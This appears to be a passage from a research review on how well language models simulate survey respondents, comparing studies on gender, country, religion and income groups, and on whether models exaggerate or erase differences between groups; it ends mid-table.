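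In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) found no difference between male and female players. They had Qwen 2.5 choose between gambles and certain payments as "Joseph" or "Kelly", repeating each of 56 choices 100 times. They then fitted a standard model of how people value money, in which a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the power α, and λ measures how heavily losses weigh. For gains, α was 1.091 for both players. For losses, λ was 0.800 for both, about half the 1.542 estimated when the prompt stated no gender, compared with about 2.25 in experiments with people. The loss estimates are less reliable because the fitted model explained those choices much less well.

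The same researchers had Gemma 7B play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Average offers were between 46 and 48 percent of the sum for every combination of genders.

Yet models do associate women with caution when asked directly. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), two models were given descriptions of people and classified each person as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. They tended to call men risk-loving and women risk-averse. A model may therefore describe a woman as cautious without making cautious bets when it simulates her. The two studies used different models, so the difference in task may not fully explain the difference in results, but researchers shouldn't assume that a result from one kind of question holds for the other.

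The recent evidence on pay and care comes from models giving advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (October 2026) asked four leading models for help with job negotiations on behalf of otherwise equivalent women and men. The models recommended higher salaries for men. They prioritised terms on flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and on compensation, promotion and mobility for men. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also found that some models gave women substantially lower salary advice. The gap was widest when several traits were combined. In 35 of 40 experiments, the models advised a male Asian expatriate to ask for significantly more than a female Hispanic refugee.

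Neither study shows how a simulated woman would answer a survey about her own pay or working hours. Both compare the models' advice for women with their advice for men, so they cannot show whether that gap is wider than the gap between what real women and men request. But the associations they found could plausibly carry over into simulated answers about work and family.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) surveyed people in India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does twelve jobs and ten domestic tasks. As with risk, the result depended on what the models were asked to do. They reproduced local patterns when asked about them, but favoured men when generating media in local languages. Americans' impressions of who does the twelve jobs had a correlation of 0.95 with official employment figures, compared with only 0.42 in the Indian survey. The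 choice of benchmark therefore matters, because a simulated Indian respondent should reproduce what Indians believe, even where the official figures differ.

### Accuracy for women and for men

Accuracy usually differs little by gender. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 31 World Values Survey questions, using data from about 2,300 real Americans. The persona prompt included up to eight facts about each person, and the comparison prompt included none.

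| Model | Women, no persona | Women, with persona | Men, no persona | Men, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.1% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.6% | 40.2% | 39.6% | 39.5% |

The largest difference in accuracy between women and men in the table is one percentage point. The gap was much wider between white and Black people when Qwen3 was given personas, as it got 40.7 percent of white people's answers right and 36.8 percent of Black people's. Random guessing would have been right about 28 percent of the time.

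*SocioBench* (2025) found that the models consistently simulated women more accurately than men on the topics of citizenship and of family and gender roles. Accuracy was low for everyone, generally between 30 and 40 percent.

In an older test on the European Social Survey, the less accurate model had more equal errors for women and men. Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, told models a person's gender, birth year and country, then asked whether the government should reduce differences in income. Llama 2 7B made large errors of about the same size for both genders. GPT-3.5's errors were smaller but differed more between women and men. Its average answer for women was close to the real average, but nearly all of its simulated women gave the same answer. Geng and colleagues present these results as charts, without an accuracy score for each gender.

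A model can be equally accurate for women and men and still get the difference between them wrong. Suppose 50 percent of women and 40 percent of men agree with a statement. A model that reports 45 percent for both erases the gap, and one that reports 55 and 35 percent doubles it, yet both are 5 points off for each gender. Erasing the gap is a real risk, because much of the models' accuracy in *Population Fidelity* came from answering near the survey average.

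### Women who are also rich, poor or religious

Real women differ by class and religion, so a simulation has to combine these traits with gender. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the effects of gender and income are roughly additive in real groups.

In Pew's data, 34 percent of Americans worried a lot about paying their bills, compared with 12 percent of those earning at least $100,000. If women were 3 points more likely than average to worry a lot, we would expect about 15 percent of high-earning women to do so (12 + 3). A model would produce 37 percent if it used only gender and 12 percent if it used only income.

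The models' errors indicate which facts they used. If a model uses both facts, its errors about high-earning women should resemble the sum of its errors about women and about high earners. In 78 percent of cases, GPT-4o-mini's errors were closer to one of these alone than to their sum. Because of random variation, that figure would be about 40 percent for a model that combined the facts perfectly and 84 percent for one that always ignored one of them. The figures for the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 79 and 78 percent. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to combine both facts made no difference.

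Which fact the models kept was close to random, but they kept gender 12.5 points more often than its influence on real answers warranted. They kept income 3 points more often than warranted, religion 5 points less often, and race 9.5 points less often. A simulated Jewish woman is therefore too likely to answer simply as a woman.

The models were already wrong about women in general and high earners in general, so correcting only how they combine the two traits would not make their answers accurate. Adding up real survey figures for each trait gave an average error of 0.062 for pairs of traits, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who has real answers by gender and by income can therefore estimate high-earning women's answers without a model.

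A model can get the average for women right even if it ignores a trait that divides them. Suppose 80 percent of secular women and 40 percent of religious women support legal abortion, and the two groups are the same size. A model that ignores religion and reports 60 percent for both is right about women overall, but 20 points too low for secular women and 20 points too high for religious women. GPT-3.5 had the same fault in the European test, where its simulated women were nearly unanimous and a correct average hid errors about both supporters and opponents of redistribution.

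### Non-binary respondents

None of the accuracy tests above includes non-binary people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had only two gender categories to work with, and Geng and colleagues' prompts offered only "man" or "woman".

Human surveys reach few non-binary people, which makes it hard to check a model's simulation of them. If one person in a hundred is non-binary, a survey of 5,000 people reaches about fifty. On a question that divides them evenly, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, several times the typical gender difference in Pew's data. If a model's answer differed from the survey result by 10 points, a researcher could not tell whether the model was wrong.

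Researchers can deliberately recruit more non-binary people, as *In your own words* (2026) did to study how people describe their identities. One of its samples had 150 participants, of whom 120 (80 percent) were non-binary. A sample of 120 lowers the margin of error to about 9 points. That figure assumes a random sample of non-binary people, but these participants came from a paid online panel.

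The available evidence concerns portrayals. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) questioned models and 97 people, and both expressed more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities, most strongly of non-binary and bisexual people. Only about two of the 97 people (2 percent) were non-binary. The human answers therefore record what others think of non-binary people, and a simulation that matched them would reproduce the stereotype.

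In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants called ChatGPT's portrayals of non-binary people condescending and stereotypical. Women in the study objected that the portrayals reduced non-binary people to their struggles. These complaints are a reason to distrust a simulated non-binary respondent, but they don't measure how much its survey answers would differ from those of real non-binary people.

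## How well do models answer as people from different countries?

When a prompt names no country, every model's answers resemble those of some populations more than others. A model may still be able to answer accurately as somebody from a country its default answers don't resemble. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of how justifiable divorce is, Swedes average 8, Ghanaians average 3, and a model answers 7 by default, which is closer to the Swedish average. If the model answers 3 when the prompt describes a Ghanaian, its default does not bias a simulation of Ghana. If it answers 5, the prompt has moved it only halfway from its default to the Ghanaian average.

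### Default answers

Early studies found that models' answers leaned towards those of Western and English-speaking countries. Wang (2026) summarises two of them in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the GlobalOpinionQA test from international survey questions and found that default answers were closer to some nations' answers than to others'. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with data on values from 107 countries and territories and found that the default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In both studies, naming a country shifted the answers but did not make them match that country's.

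A newer model shows the same lean. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map uses World Values Survey answers to score each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. When Gemma answered as a typical human, it landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. When it answered as the average person of a named country, it moved towards that country's position but consistently fell short of it.

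Catholic Europe is some distance from the English-speaking position that Tao and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, so the difference may not reflect a trend. Refusals also make default positions hard to measure. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which put European Social Survey questions to each model 20 times, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 to 20.8 percent. If a model mostly refuses sensitive questions, its measured position depends on its answers to the less sensitive ones.

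### What a country's name adds

Wang's own experiment measures how much the name of a country contributes to a simulation. It uses 42 questions from round 11 of the European Social Survey and 685 real people from each of 30 countries. Two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as each person. For every question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated national averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the simulated averages rise and fall in step with the real ones, and 0 means they are unrelated.

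When the prompt gave Qwen only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, while a full profile of 20 facts gave 0.44. Information about education, work and income made the ranking of countries worse, and household income alone caused nearly all of that loss.

Wang also gave every respondent the wrong country while leaving the rest of the full profile unchanged. On questions with a normal answer scale, the median correlation with the person's real country was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The correlation stayed well above zero without a name because other facts in the profile hint at the country. Since a wrong name lowered the correlation more than omitting the name did, the model must have been using it. But the answers matched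 the wrongly named country hardly any better than the real one, so changing the name was not enough to make the model answer convincingly as someone from another country.

The simulated averages can be wrong despite a correlation of 0.52. When the prompt gave only the country's name, they varied between countries about a fifth as much as the real averages. With the full profile, they were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria.

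Wang got better predictions without a language model, by averaging the real answers of each country's neighbours. The median correlation was 0.55, about the same as when the model was given only the country's name, but the typical error was 5.6 percent of the scale, compared with 18.0 percent for the model with full profiles. The neighbours' average had the smaller error on 41 of the 42 questions. Like the demographic baseline, this method works only for questions that somebody has already asked.

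Readers of such studies should check how the researchers calculated a correlation. When Wang pooled all questions and countries into a single calculation, the correlation rose to 0.82. Some questions use a scale of 0 to 10 and others a much shorter one, so a model can score well on the pooled measure without any knowledge of the countries, just by giving larger numbers on the longer scales.

### Why some countries came out in reverse order

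The correlation varied widely between questions. It was close to 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system. It was −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, so the most tolerant countries tended to come out as the least tolerant. It was −0.73 for whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt.

Most of these reversals came from the answer scale rather than from gross ignorance of Europe. On some questions, the lowest number means the strongest agreement. Human respondents see a card that explains this, but the model's prompt gave only a range of numbers, and the model apparently treated a higher number as more agreement. Of the 11 questions on which it reversed the order of countries, 10 had this kind of scale.

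Wang tested the explanation by describing both ends of the scale in words on 22 questions. Adding the country's name had previously made the ranking worse on most of the backward scales, but with the ends described, it improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 backward scales in the main comparison and on all the others. Llama showed the same effect. Researchers who give models bare numbers can therefore mistake a misread scale for a cultural bias.

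The direction of the scale explains about two thirds of the variation between questions. In the remaining variation, models did relatively well on trust in institutions and life satisfaction, and worse on income, health and safety. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people say publicly about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. Journalists and academics often write about how much Finns trust their parliament, but few rank countries by how safe people feel walking home after dark. Wang proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test, though it fits Ratto's finding that models erased differences between groups on questions about lived experience.

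### Tests beyond Europe

In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on six countries from the World Values Survey. The main question was whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. They measured agreement between simulated and real individuals using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa.

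Even for Americans, demographics contributed little to the score. In a further test restricted to Americans who had chosen one of the two priorities, kappa was 0.270 when the prompt included facts such as donations to environmental groups, and 0.000 when it did not. The gap between countries may therefore partly reflect how strongly such facts correlate with the answer in each country. Qu and Wang had no statistical baseline to distinguish this from a failure of the model.

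A simulation of the Global Preferences Survey covers far more of the world. The original survey measured six economic traits, including patience and willingness to take risks, in about 80,000 people from 76 countries. In 2024 and 2025, seven models answered it for about 70,000 of these people. The prompts gave each person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills, and were in the country's main survey language. GPT-4o-mini also answered in English, making eight sets of answers.

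The table shows the percentage of countries in which the simulated and real answers of individuals had a positive correlation. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Trait | All eight sets | GPT-4o-mini, local language | GPT-4o-mini, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 98.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Patience | 97.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Altruism | 92.5% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Punishing unfairness | 85.3% | 87.8% | 98.6% |
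| Returning favours | 83.3% | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| Trust in other people | 50.7% | 83.8% | 36.5% |

The models usually got the direction of the correlations right for risk-taking and patience, in poor countries as well as rich ones. But the percentages reflect only the sign of each correlation, so a correlation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.5. In Wang's European test, the median correlation between individuals' simulated and real answers was 0.028 at best, compared with 0.210 for a statistical model using five demographic facts.

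Trust was the exception, and newer models were no better at simulating it. Simulated and actual trust correlated positively in 85 percent of countries for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the seven models, but in only 22 percent for GPT-4o. In most countries, the people GPT-4o simulated as more trusting tended to be less trusting in reality.

### Asking in the local language

A prompt in Japanese suggests Japan without naming it, and researchers sometimes hope that it will also lead the model to draw on what Japanese people have written. There is little evidence that it does. Qu and Wang used Swedish, Portuguese and Japanese prompts for Sweden, Brazil and Japan, and Japan's score was still close to chance. Across the six countries, kappa correlated at 0.971 with being Western and only 0.101 with having English as a main language. Six countries are far too few to estimate these correlations precisely.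 They reflect good results for the United States and Sweden, but not for English-speaking Singapore and South Africa.

The two GPT-4o-mini runs in the table allow a more direct comparison of languages, because their prompts both named the country and differed only in language. The English prompts gave better results on four of the six traits and worse results on returning favours and trust. The large drop in trust may be partly due to a programming error. In the local-language run, the script treated an answer of 0 as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number, an error the researchers fixed before the English run. GPT-4o did badly on trust even in local languages, so the choice of language does not solve the problem by itself.

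Naous and colleagues (2024), whom Wang cites, found that multilingual and Arabic models favoured Western over Arab cultural references even in Arabic-language tasks. Wang's prompts were all in English, and the country's name alone had a large effect on national averages. Researchers who write prompts in the local language should therefore still name the country and not rely on translation to make the answers more accurate.

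### Describing values instead of a nationality

Abels and colleagues tried to replace the model's assumptions about a country with information about its people. To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and took each person's answers to the ten questions used to build the Inglehart–Welzel map. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The simulated respondent received these sentences and answered other questions from the survey. The researchers then averaged the predicted probabilities over all the simulated respondents.

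A model told that somebody opposes homosexuality may answer as if the person were conservative about everything. Sentences written to discourage this produced smaller errors than sentences that stated only the opinion. The wording of the general instruction to answer as a person from the country made only a modest difference.

The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on 35 questions in ten countries. One was the United Kingdom, and the other nine lie at the edges of the cultural map, among them Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. In most combinations of model and country, the model predicted national averages better when given personas that described someone's values than when given a country's name or a demographic profile. These personas helped most in countries that models otherwise simulate badly, such as Ghana, so they narrowed the gap between those countries and the United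 Kingdom. Adding a nationality to these personas made little further difference.

The simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones. A common remedy is to raise the model's "temperature", *T*, which flattens the probabilities of the answer options. On an ordered scale, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues added a second term that restores the average:

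$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \exp(\beta r_k)$$

Here *p* is the model's original probability for option *k*, *q* is the corrected one, and *r* is the option's number on the scale. The researchers choose *T* to match the variety of real answers on the other questions, then set β to keep the average unchanged.

Suppose a model gives the five options of a scale probabilities of 1, 4, 15, 70 and 10 percent, so the average answer is 3.84. Raising *T* from 1 to 2 cuts the fourth option from 70 to 45 percent, but it also lowers the average to 3.58. Choosing β to bring the average back to 3.84 gives the fourth option 49 percent and the fifth 24. The answers are now more varied, but the estimate of national opinion is the same as before the correction, so any error in it remains.

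Unlike a prompt that names a country, value personas require a recent values survey of that country. Some of the test questions, such as those on religion and divorce, also cover similar subjects to the items that describe the personas. Abels and colleagues compared their method only with other prompts, so it is unclear whether it would outperform the simple average of neighbouring countries, which did better than Wang's models. The method may also suit national averages better than individuals, as Suchecki and Florès found that models already give personal values more weight than they have among real people.

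### Differences inside a country

A national average doesn't show how much people within a country disagree. On the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, Singaporeans rated the acceptability of divorce 4.14 on average, with a standard deviation of almost 3, so many of them found it far more or far less acceptable than the average. A simulation that answered 4 for every Singaporean would nearly match the national average but give the wrong answer for most individuals.

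Wang's models came close to this kind of simulation. In a repeat run, 95 percent of the variation in Qwen's answers within a country was random. The answers of a thousand simulated Poles were in effect one assumption about Poland, repeated with random variation. That assumption could come from survey results, journalism or stereotypes, and we can't tell which from a match with the national average. Wang compares this with an older finding that people tend to agree about a nation's character even when their view doesn't match the nation's measured personality traits.

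Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 real Singaporeans with GPT-5.4. Each profile contained 14 facts, including religion, ethnicity, job and self-described class. The model answered either a few questions per request or the whole questionnaire at once. In the table, 1 means never justifiable and 10 means always justifiable.

| Behaviour or practice | Real average | Simulated, a few questions at a time | Simulated, all at once |
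|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 5.33 |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.43 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans were more permissive about divorce and homosexuality than real Singaporeans but stricter about fraud, so shifting all the answers in a conservative or liberal direction would not correct the errors. Almost every simulated Singaporean said that benefits fraud is never justifiable. Errors were larger on the immigration questions, relative to the spread of real answers. For example, simulated respondents tended to agree that immigration to Singapore gives asylum to persecuted refugees, while real Singaporeans tended to disagree. The simulated respondents may have answered about immigration in general rather than about Singapore. A simulated respondent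 gave the same answer as the matching real person on about 40 percent of questions.

Lam and colleagues cite a separate study by Tan and colleagues (2026), which found that simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Singapore has a Chinese majority, so a simulation can come close to the national average while misrepresenting Malays.

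In South Korea, the largest differences were between age groups. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, compared about 8,000 invented Koreans per model with a national survey on the use of digital services such as streaming and messaging. The prompts were entirely in Korean, and one of the two models, EXAONE, comes from the Korean company LG. Even so, EXAONE's estimates for 2024 were off by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

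Gemini exaggerated the effect of age and underestimated how many older Koreans use streaming services, while EXAONE's errors looked more like a general tendency to answer yes. Among groups defined by sex and age, the errors for the most overestimated and most underestimated groups differed by an average of 39.5 points for Gemini and 31.2 points for EXAONE. These figures exclude teenagers, whom the invented population barely covered. Kim and Cho conclude that the uncorrected answers added nothing useful about individual groups.

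How well models answer as Chileans depends on the question. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) simulated 1,482 participants in a 2024 Chilean survey. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94.0 percent of real answers about trust in political parties, but thirteen models matched only 44 to 55 percent of answers about the state of the national economy.

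The identical scores on political parties are suspicious. If a model gives everyone the most common answer, its precision (how often each answer it gives is correct, weighted by how common that answer really is) equals its accuracy squared. The scores on political parties fit this rule, as do those on trust in Congress, where both GPT models had an accuracy of 0.893 and a precision of 0.797, which is 0.893 squared. The models therefore probably said that every Chilean distrusts these institutions, which is right about most Chileans but provides no information about the few who trust them.

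González-Bustamante and colleagues found the closest match for people aged 45 to 59, and no clear difference between women and men or between city and countryside. They did not compare levels of education or social classes, although both had affected a Llama model's accuracy in an earlier Chilean test. Similarly, in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 failed to capture what Chinese people with low incomes or no college education think about capitalism.

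## Do models exaggerate differences between groups or erase them?

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues found that models treat people's group membership as far more decisive than it really is. In November, Wang, Shan and Ku found that models make groups look too alike. These findings can both be true, because a model can shrink the gap between two groups' averages while shrinking the variation within each group even more, so that the groups overlap less. But this explains only part of the conflict, since Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups were too wide.

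### Evidence that models exaggerate

Chen and colleagues used ten General Social Survey questions, with answers from 14,704 Americans between 2016 and 2024, and sixteen World Values Survey questions, with answers from 91,774 people in 63 countries. For each question, they picked about 100 of these people and had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answer it based on each person's profile. The American profiles included political views and party. The international ones listed age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. The researchers used one version of the prompt to ask for a single answer and another to ask for a probability for every option.

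None of the models beat the demographic baseline at matching individuals' exact answers. Exact matches give no credit for near misses, so Chen and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the real answer. On the World Values Survey, the models were off by an average of 1.83 to 2.05 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the baseline. Asking the models for probabilities and taking the most likely option raised exact matches to 27.7 percent at best, below the baseline's 38.8 percent.

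The researchers compared the share of variation in answers explained by group (eta-squared) in the real and simulated data. The share is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if everyone within a group gives the same answer and only the groups differ. One question asks whether it is better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after home and family. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' answers, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for real people and up to 67 percent for the models.

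The more capable Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did no better than Haiku 4.5. When the models gave probabilities on the American questions, the median excess over the real share was 0.104 for Sonnet and 0.059 for Haiku.

These medians are less certain than the two striking examples. The human shares come from thousands of people, but the simulated shares come from about 100 simulated people per question, and small samples inflate this measure. If 100 people in seven political groups answered at random, politics would still seem to explain about 6 percent of the variation ((7 − 1)/(100 − 1)). This effect is too small to explain a difference between 10 and 60 percent, but it may account for part of the median excess, which ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points on the American questions.

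### Evidence that models erase

Wang and colleagues tested whether models preserve real differences between groups when they answer for survey respondents. They used 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, answered by 1,000 Americans, and 27 questions on national identity from the 2023 International Social Survey Programme, answered by 1,513 Americans. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters simulated both surveys. GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated only the Pew survey.

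Every prompt contained eight of the person's real answers to other questions, but the demographic profile next to them varied. It was the person's own, with 15 facts, or it came from another respondent chosen at random, a random census record or an invented persona. In some prompts there was no profile. The models gave a probability for each answer option, and the researchers averaged these over the members of each real group.

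They then checked about 2,500 differences between pairs of groups, all of at least 5 points in the real surveys and too large to be explained by chance. A model "reproduced" a difference if its answers showed one in the same direction that met the same two conditions. The table gives the median result for the eleven open models on the Pew survey.

| Profile in the prompt | Real differences reproduced |
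|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| The person's own | 41.8% |
| Another respondent's | 11.6% |
| A random census record | 12.9% |
| An invented persona with four facts | 18.0% |

A logistic regression that used the person's own profile and the same eight answers reproduced 82 percent. It had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question, but its score shows that the prompts contained enough information to do much better.

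The gaps were also too small. With the person's own profile, the median simulated gap was about a fifth of the real one in both surveys, compared with 74 and 55 percent for the regression. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that the federal government should not make economic inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven models placed the two groups within 5 points of each other. Other gaps were reversed. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so.

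The median model reproduced 76 percent of the gaps in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the gaps in attitudes, such as views on the causes of inequality. The regression reproduced 92 and 77 percent respectively, so attitudes are somewhat harder to predict, but not nearly enough to explain the models' results. The size of the real gaps doesn't explain the difference either. Among gaps of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92 percent of those in circumstances and 34 percent of those in attitudes. Wang and colleagues call this split exploratory because they thought of it after seeing patterns in the comparisons by race.

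The figure of one fifth describes a middling open model, and results varied widely between models. On the Pew survey, the median gap between groups was 1 percent of its real size for Qwen2.5 7B, 64 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 85 percent for Gemma 4 31B. In all five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced more of the real differences. Strong recent models should therefore shrink differences less than the one-fifth figure suggests, though even the best models reproduced only about 60 percent of the differences.

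### Answering from the label

Simulated people can differ because the prompt names different groups or because it gives different information about each individual. Label-following means that the group name has more influence than the individual information. Wang and colleagues detected it with a regrouping test.

1. Shuffle the profiles, so that each person's own eight answers appear beside somebody else's demographics.
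2. Have the model answer the new questions.
3. Sort the simulated answers by the group named in the prompt, and count how many real differences appear.
4. Sort the same answers again by the group each person really belongs to, and count again.

The differences should appear mainly in step 4 if the eight answers guide the model, and in step 3 if the label does.

Stock ownership shows the contrast. Real people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those on $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped the answers by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped the same answers by real income.

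Sorting by label reproduced 36 percent of the overall differences in the Pew survey, while sorting by real group reproduced 12 percent. In the national identity survey, the figures were 25 and 12 percent. It is reasonable to follow labels to some extent, since they are normally correct, and the regression did so too. But the regression also recovered 27 percent of the differences by real group in the Pew survey, so it got much more information from the eight answers than the models did. In the national identity survey it recovered 15 percent, only slightly more than the models.

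Label-following undermines a common check on simulated respondents, which is whether they reproduce well-known differences between groups. Of the Pew differences that the models reproduced with the correct profiles, 80 percent also appeared with the shuffled profiles when the researchers sorted by label. A simulation can therefore pass this check while using almost no information about the individuals it represents. The labels may also lead models to answer as outsiders imagine the group would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison in which models' answers for a group were closer to what non-members expected members to say than to what members said.

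A party label affects some simulated people more than others. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) swapped the party label of simulated Americans, kept twelve other facts constant, and measured how much their opinions changed after a briefing. Both the label and the other facts affected the size of the change. Swapping the label altered the opinion shift by 0.38 points for simulated people with typically Democratic demographics and by 0.13 points for those with typically Republican ones.

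### How a gap can shrink while the group explains more

The share explained by group depends on two quantities. One is the group gap, the distance between the groups' averages. The other is the spread within a group, or how much its members differ from each other. For two groups of equal size whose averages are *d* apart, with a standard deviation of *s* inside each group,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4s^2}$$

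On a question with a ten-point scale, two groups of real people might average 5.5 and 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each. The gap is 1 point, and group membership explains 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, of the variance. Most people in one group would agree with many people in the other.

Suppose a model simulates the same groups, producing averages of 5.9 and 6.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.2 in each. The gap has shrunk fivefold, to 0.2 points, but the share of variance explained by group is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.20, about five times the real figure. A researcher comparing averages would be right to report that the model had nearly erased the difference, and one comparing the share explained would be right to report that it had exaggerated the group's importance about fivefold.

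The word "flattening" adds to the confusion. Some researchers use it to mean that groups become too similar to each other, while others mean that the members of a group become too similar to one another. Both have happened in this example.

Something similar happened in the European simulation by Suchecki and Florès, on a question about interest in politics. They measured how much of the variation in answers was explained by a whole profile of 31 facts, rather than by a single group. The profile explained 21 percent of the variation among real people, compared with 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41 percent for GPT-5-mini. But the simulated answers varied little. About 80 percent of Gemini's answers and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33 percent of real people's. In absolute terms, the differences between profiles produced half as much variation in Gemini's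 answers as in real ones, and a quarter as much in GPT-5-mini's.

Most of their other questions did not follow this pattern. Averaged over all fifteen questions, differences between profiles produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers varied more between profiles than real people's answers varied in total. Models can therefore also exaggerate differences between groups in absolute terms, which a narrow spread within groups cannot explain.

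### Why do some studies find wider gaps?

Chen and colleagues found wider gaps between groups as well as larger shares explained. The median gap was 1.3 to 4.7 times the real one, depending on the model and the survey. Wang and colleagues found the reverse, and the choice of models does not explain why, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its gaps were too wide in Chen and colleagues' study, but in Wang and colleagues' study its median gap was 27 percent of the real size on the Pew survey and 6 percent on the national identity survey.

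One important difference is which gaps the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues counted only gaps between groups that really differ, so any differences a model invented between similar groups would not affect their result. Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups hardly differ. Real people's views on whether the government should provide for people varied by under 5 points between education levels, but Sonnet 4.6's answers varied by 74 points. Wang and colleagues' method would have excluded this case.

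They also treated reversed gaps differently. Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates agree with a statement, and a model swaps the two figures. Chen and colleagues subtracted the lowest group from the highest, whichever groups those were, so they would record the correct gap of 20 points. Wang and colleagues would record minus 20 points, which lowers their median. A model with large gaps in the wrong places can therefore appear to exaggerate differences by Chen's method and flatten them by Wang's. This fits Ratto's finding that models widened some differences, shrank others and rarely reproduced which groups differ most.

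A single simulation can both exaggerate and erase differences between groups. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared preregistered predictions with a real survey. The simulated respondents correctly predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four characteristics tested. But they showed almost no difference between city and county residents in how long they keep their windows open (0.07 standard deviations), while in the survey city residents kept them open much longer (0.41). They also showed Black respondents keeping windows open for much less time than white respondents (−0.41), when the real difference was small and in the other direction (0.11).

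Sample size could also account for part of the typical widening. Chen and colleagues calculated the real gaps from everyone in the survey but the simulated ones from about 100 people per question, and chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups more when the groups are small. If 100 people were divided evenly between seven political groups, and each had a 50 percent chance of answering yes whatever their politics, the highest and lowest groups would still differ by about 36 points on average. A model that answers more predictably produces less of this noise, and noise alone is very unlikely to produce a 74-point gap.

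#### Party labels

It probably matters more that Chen and colleagues' American profiles stated people's political views and party, while Wang and colleagues' profiles stated neither. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured what happens when the profile includes both. Their simulated samples were as large as the human ones, so small groups do not distort the comparison. The table shows their results for a survey of 622 online workers on climate, taxes, financial regulation, infrastructure and veterans' care. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the real one, so 1 would be correct.

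| Measure | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
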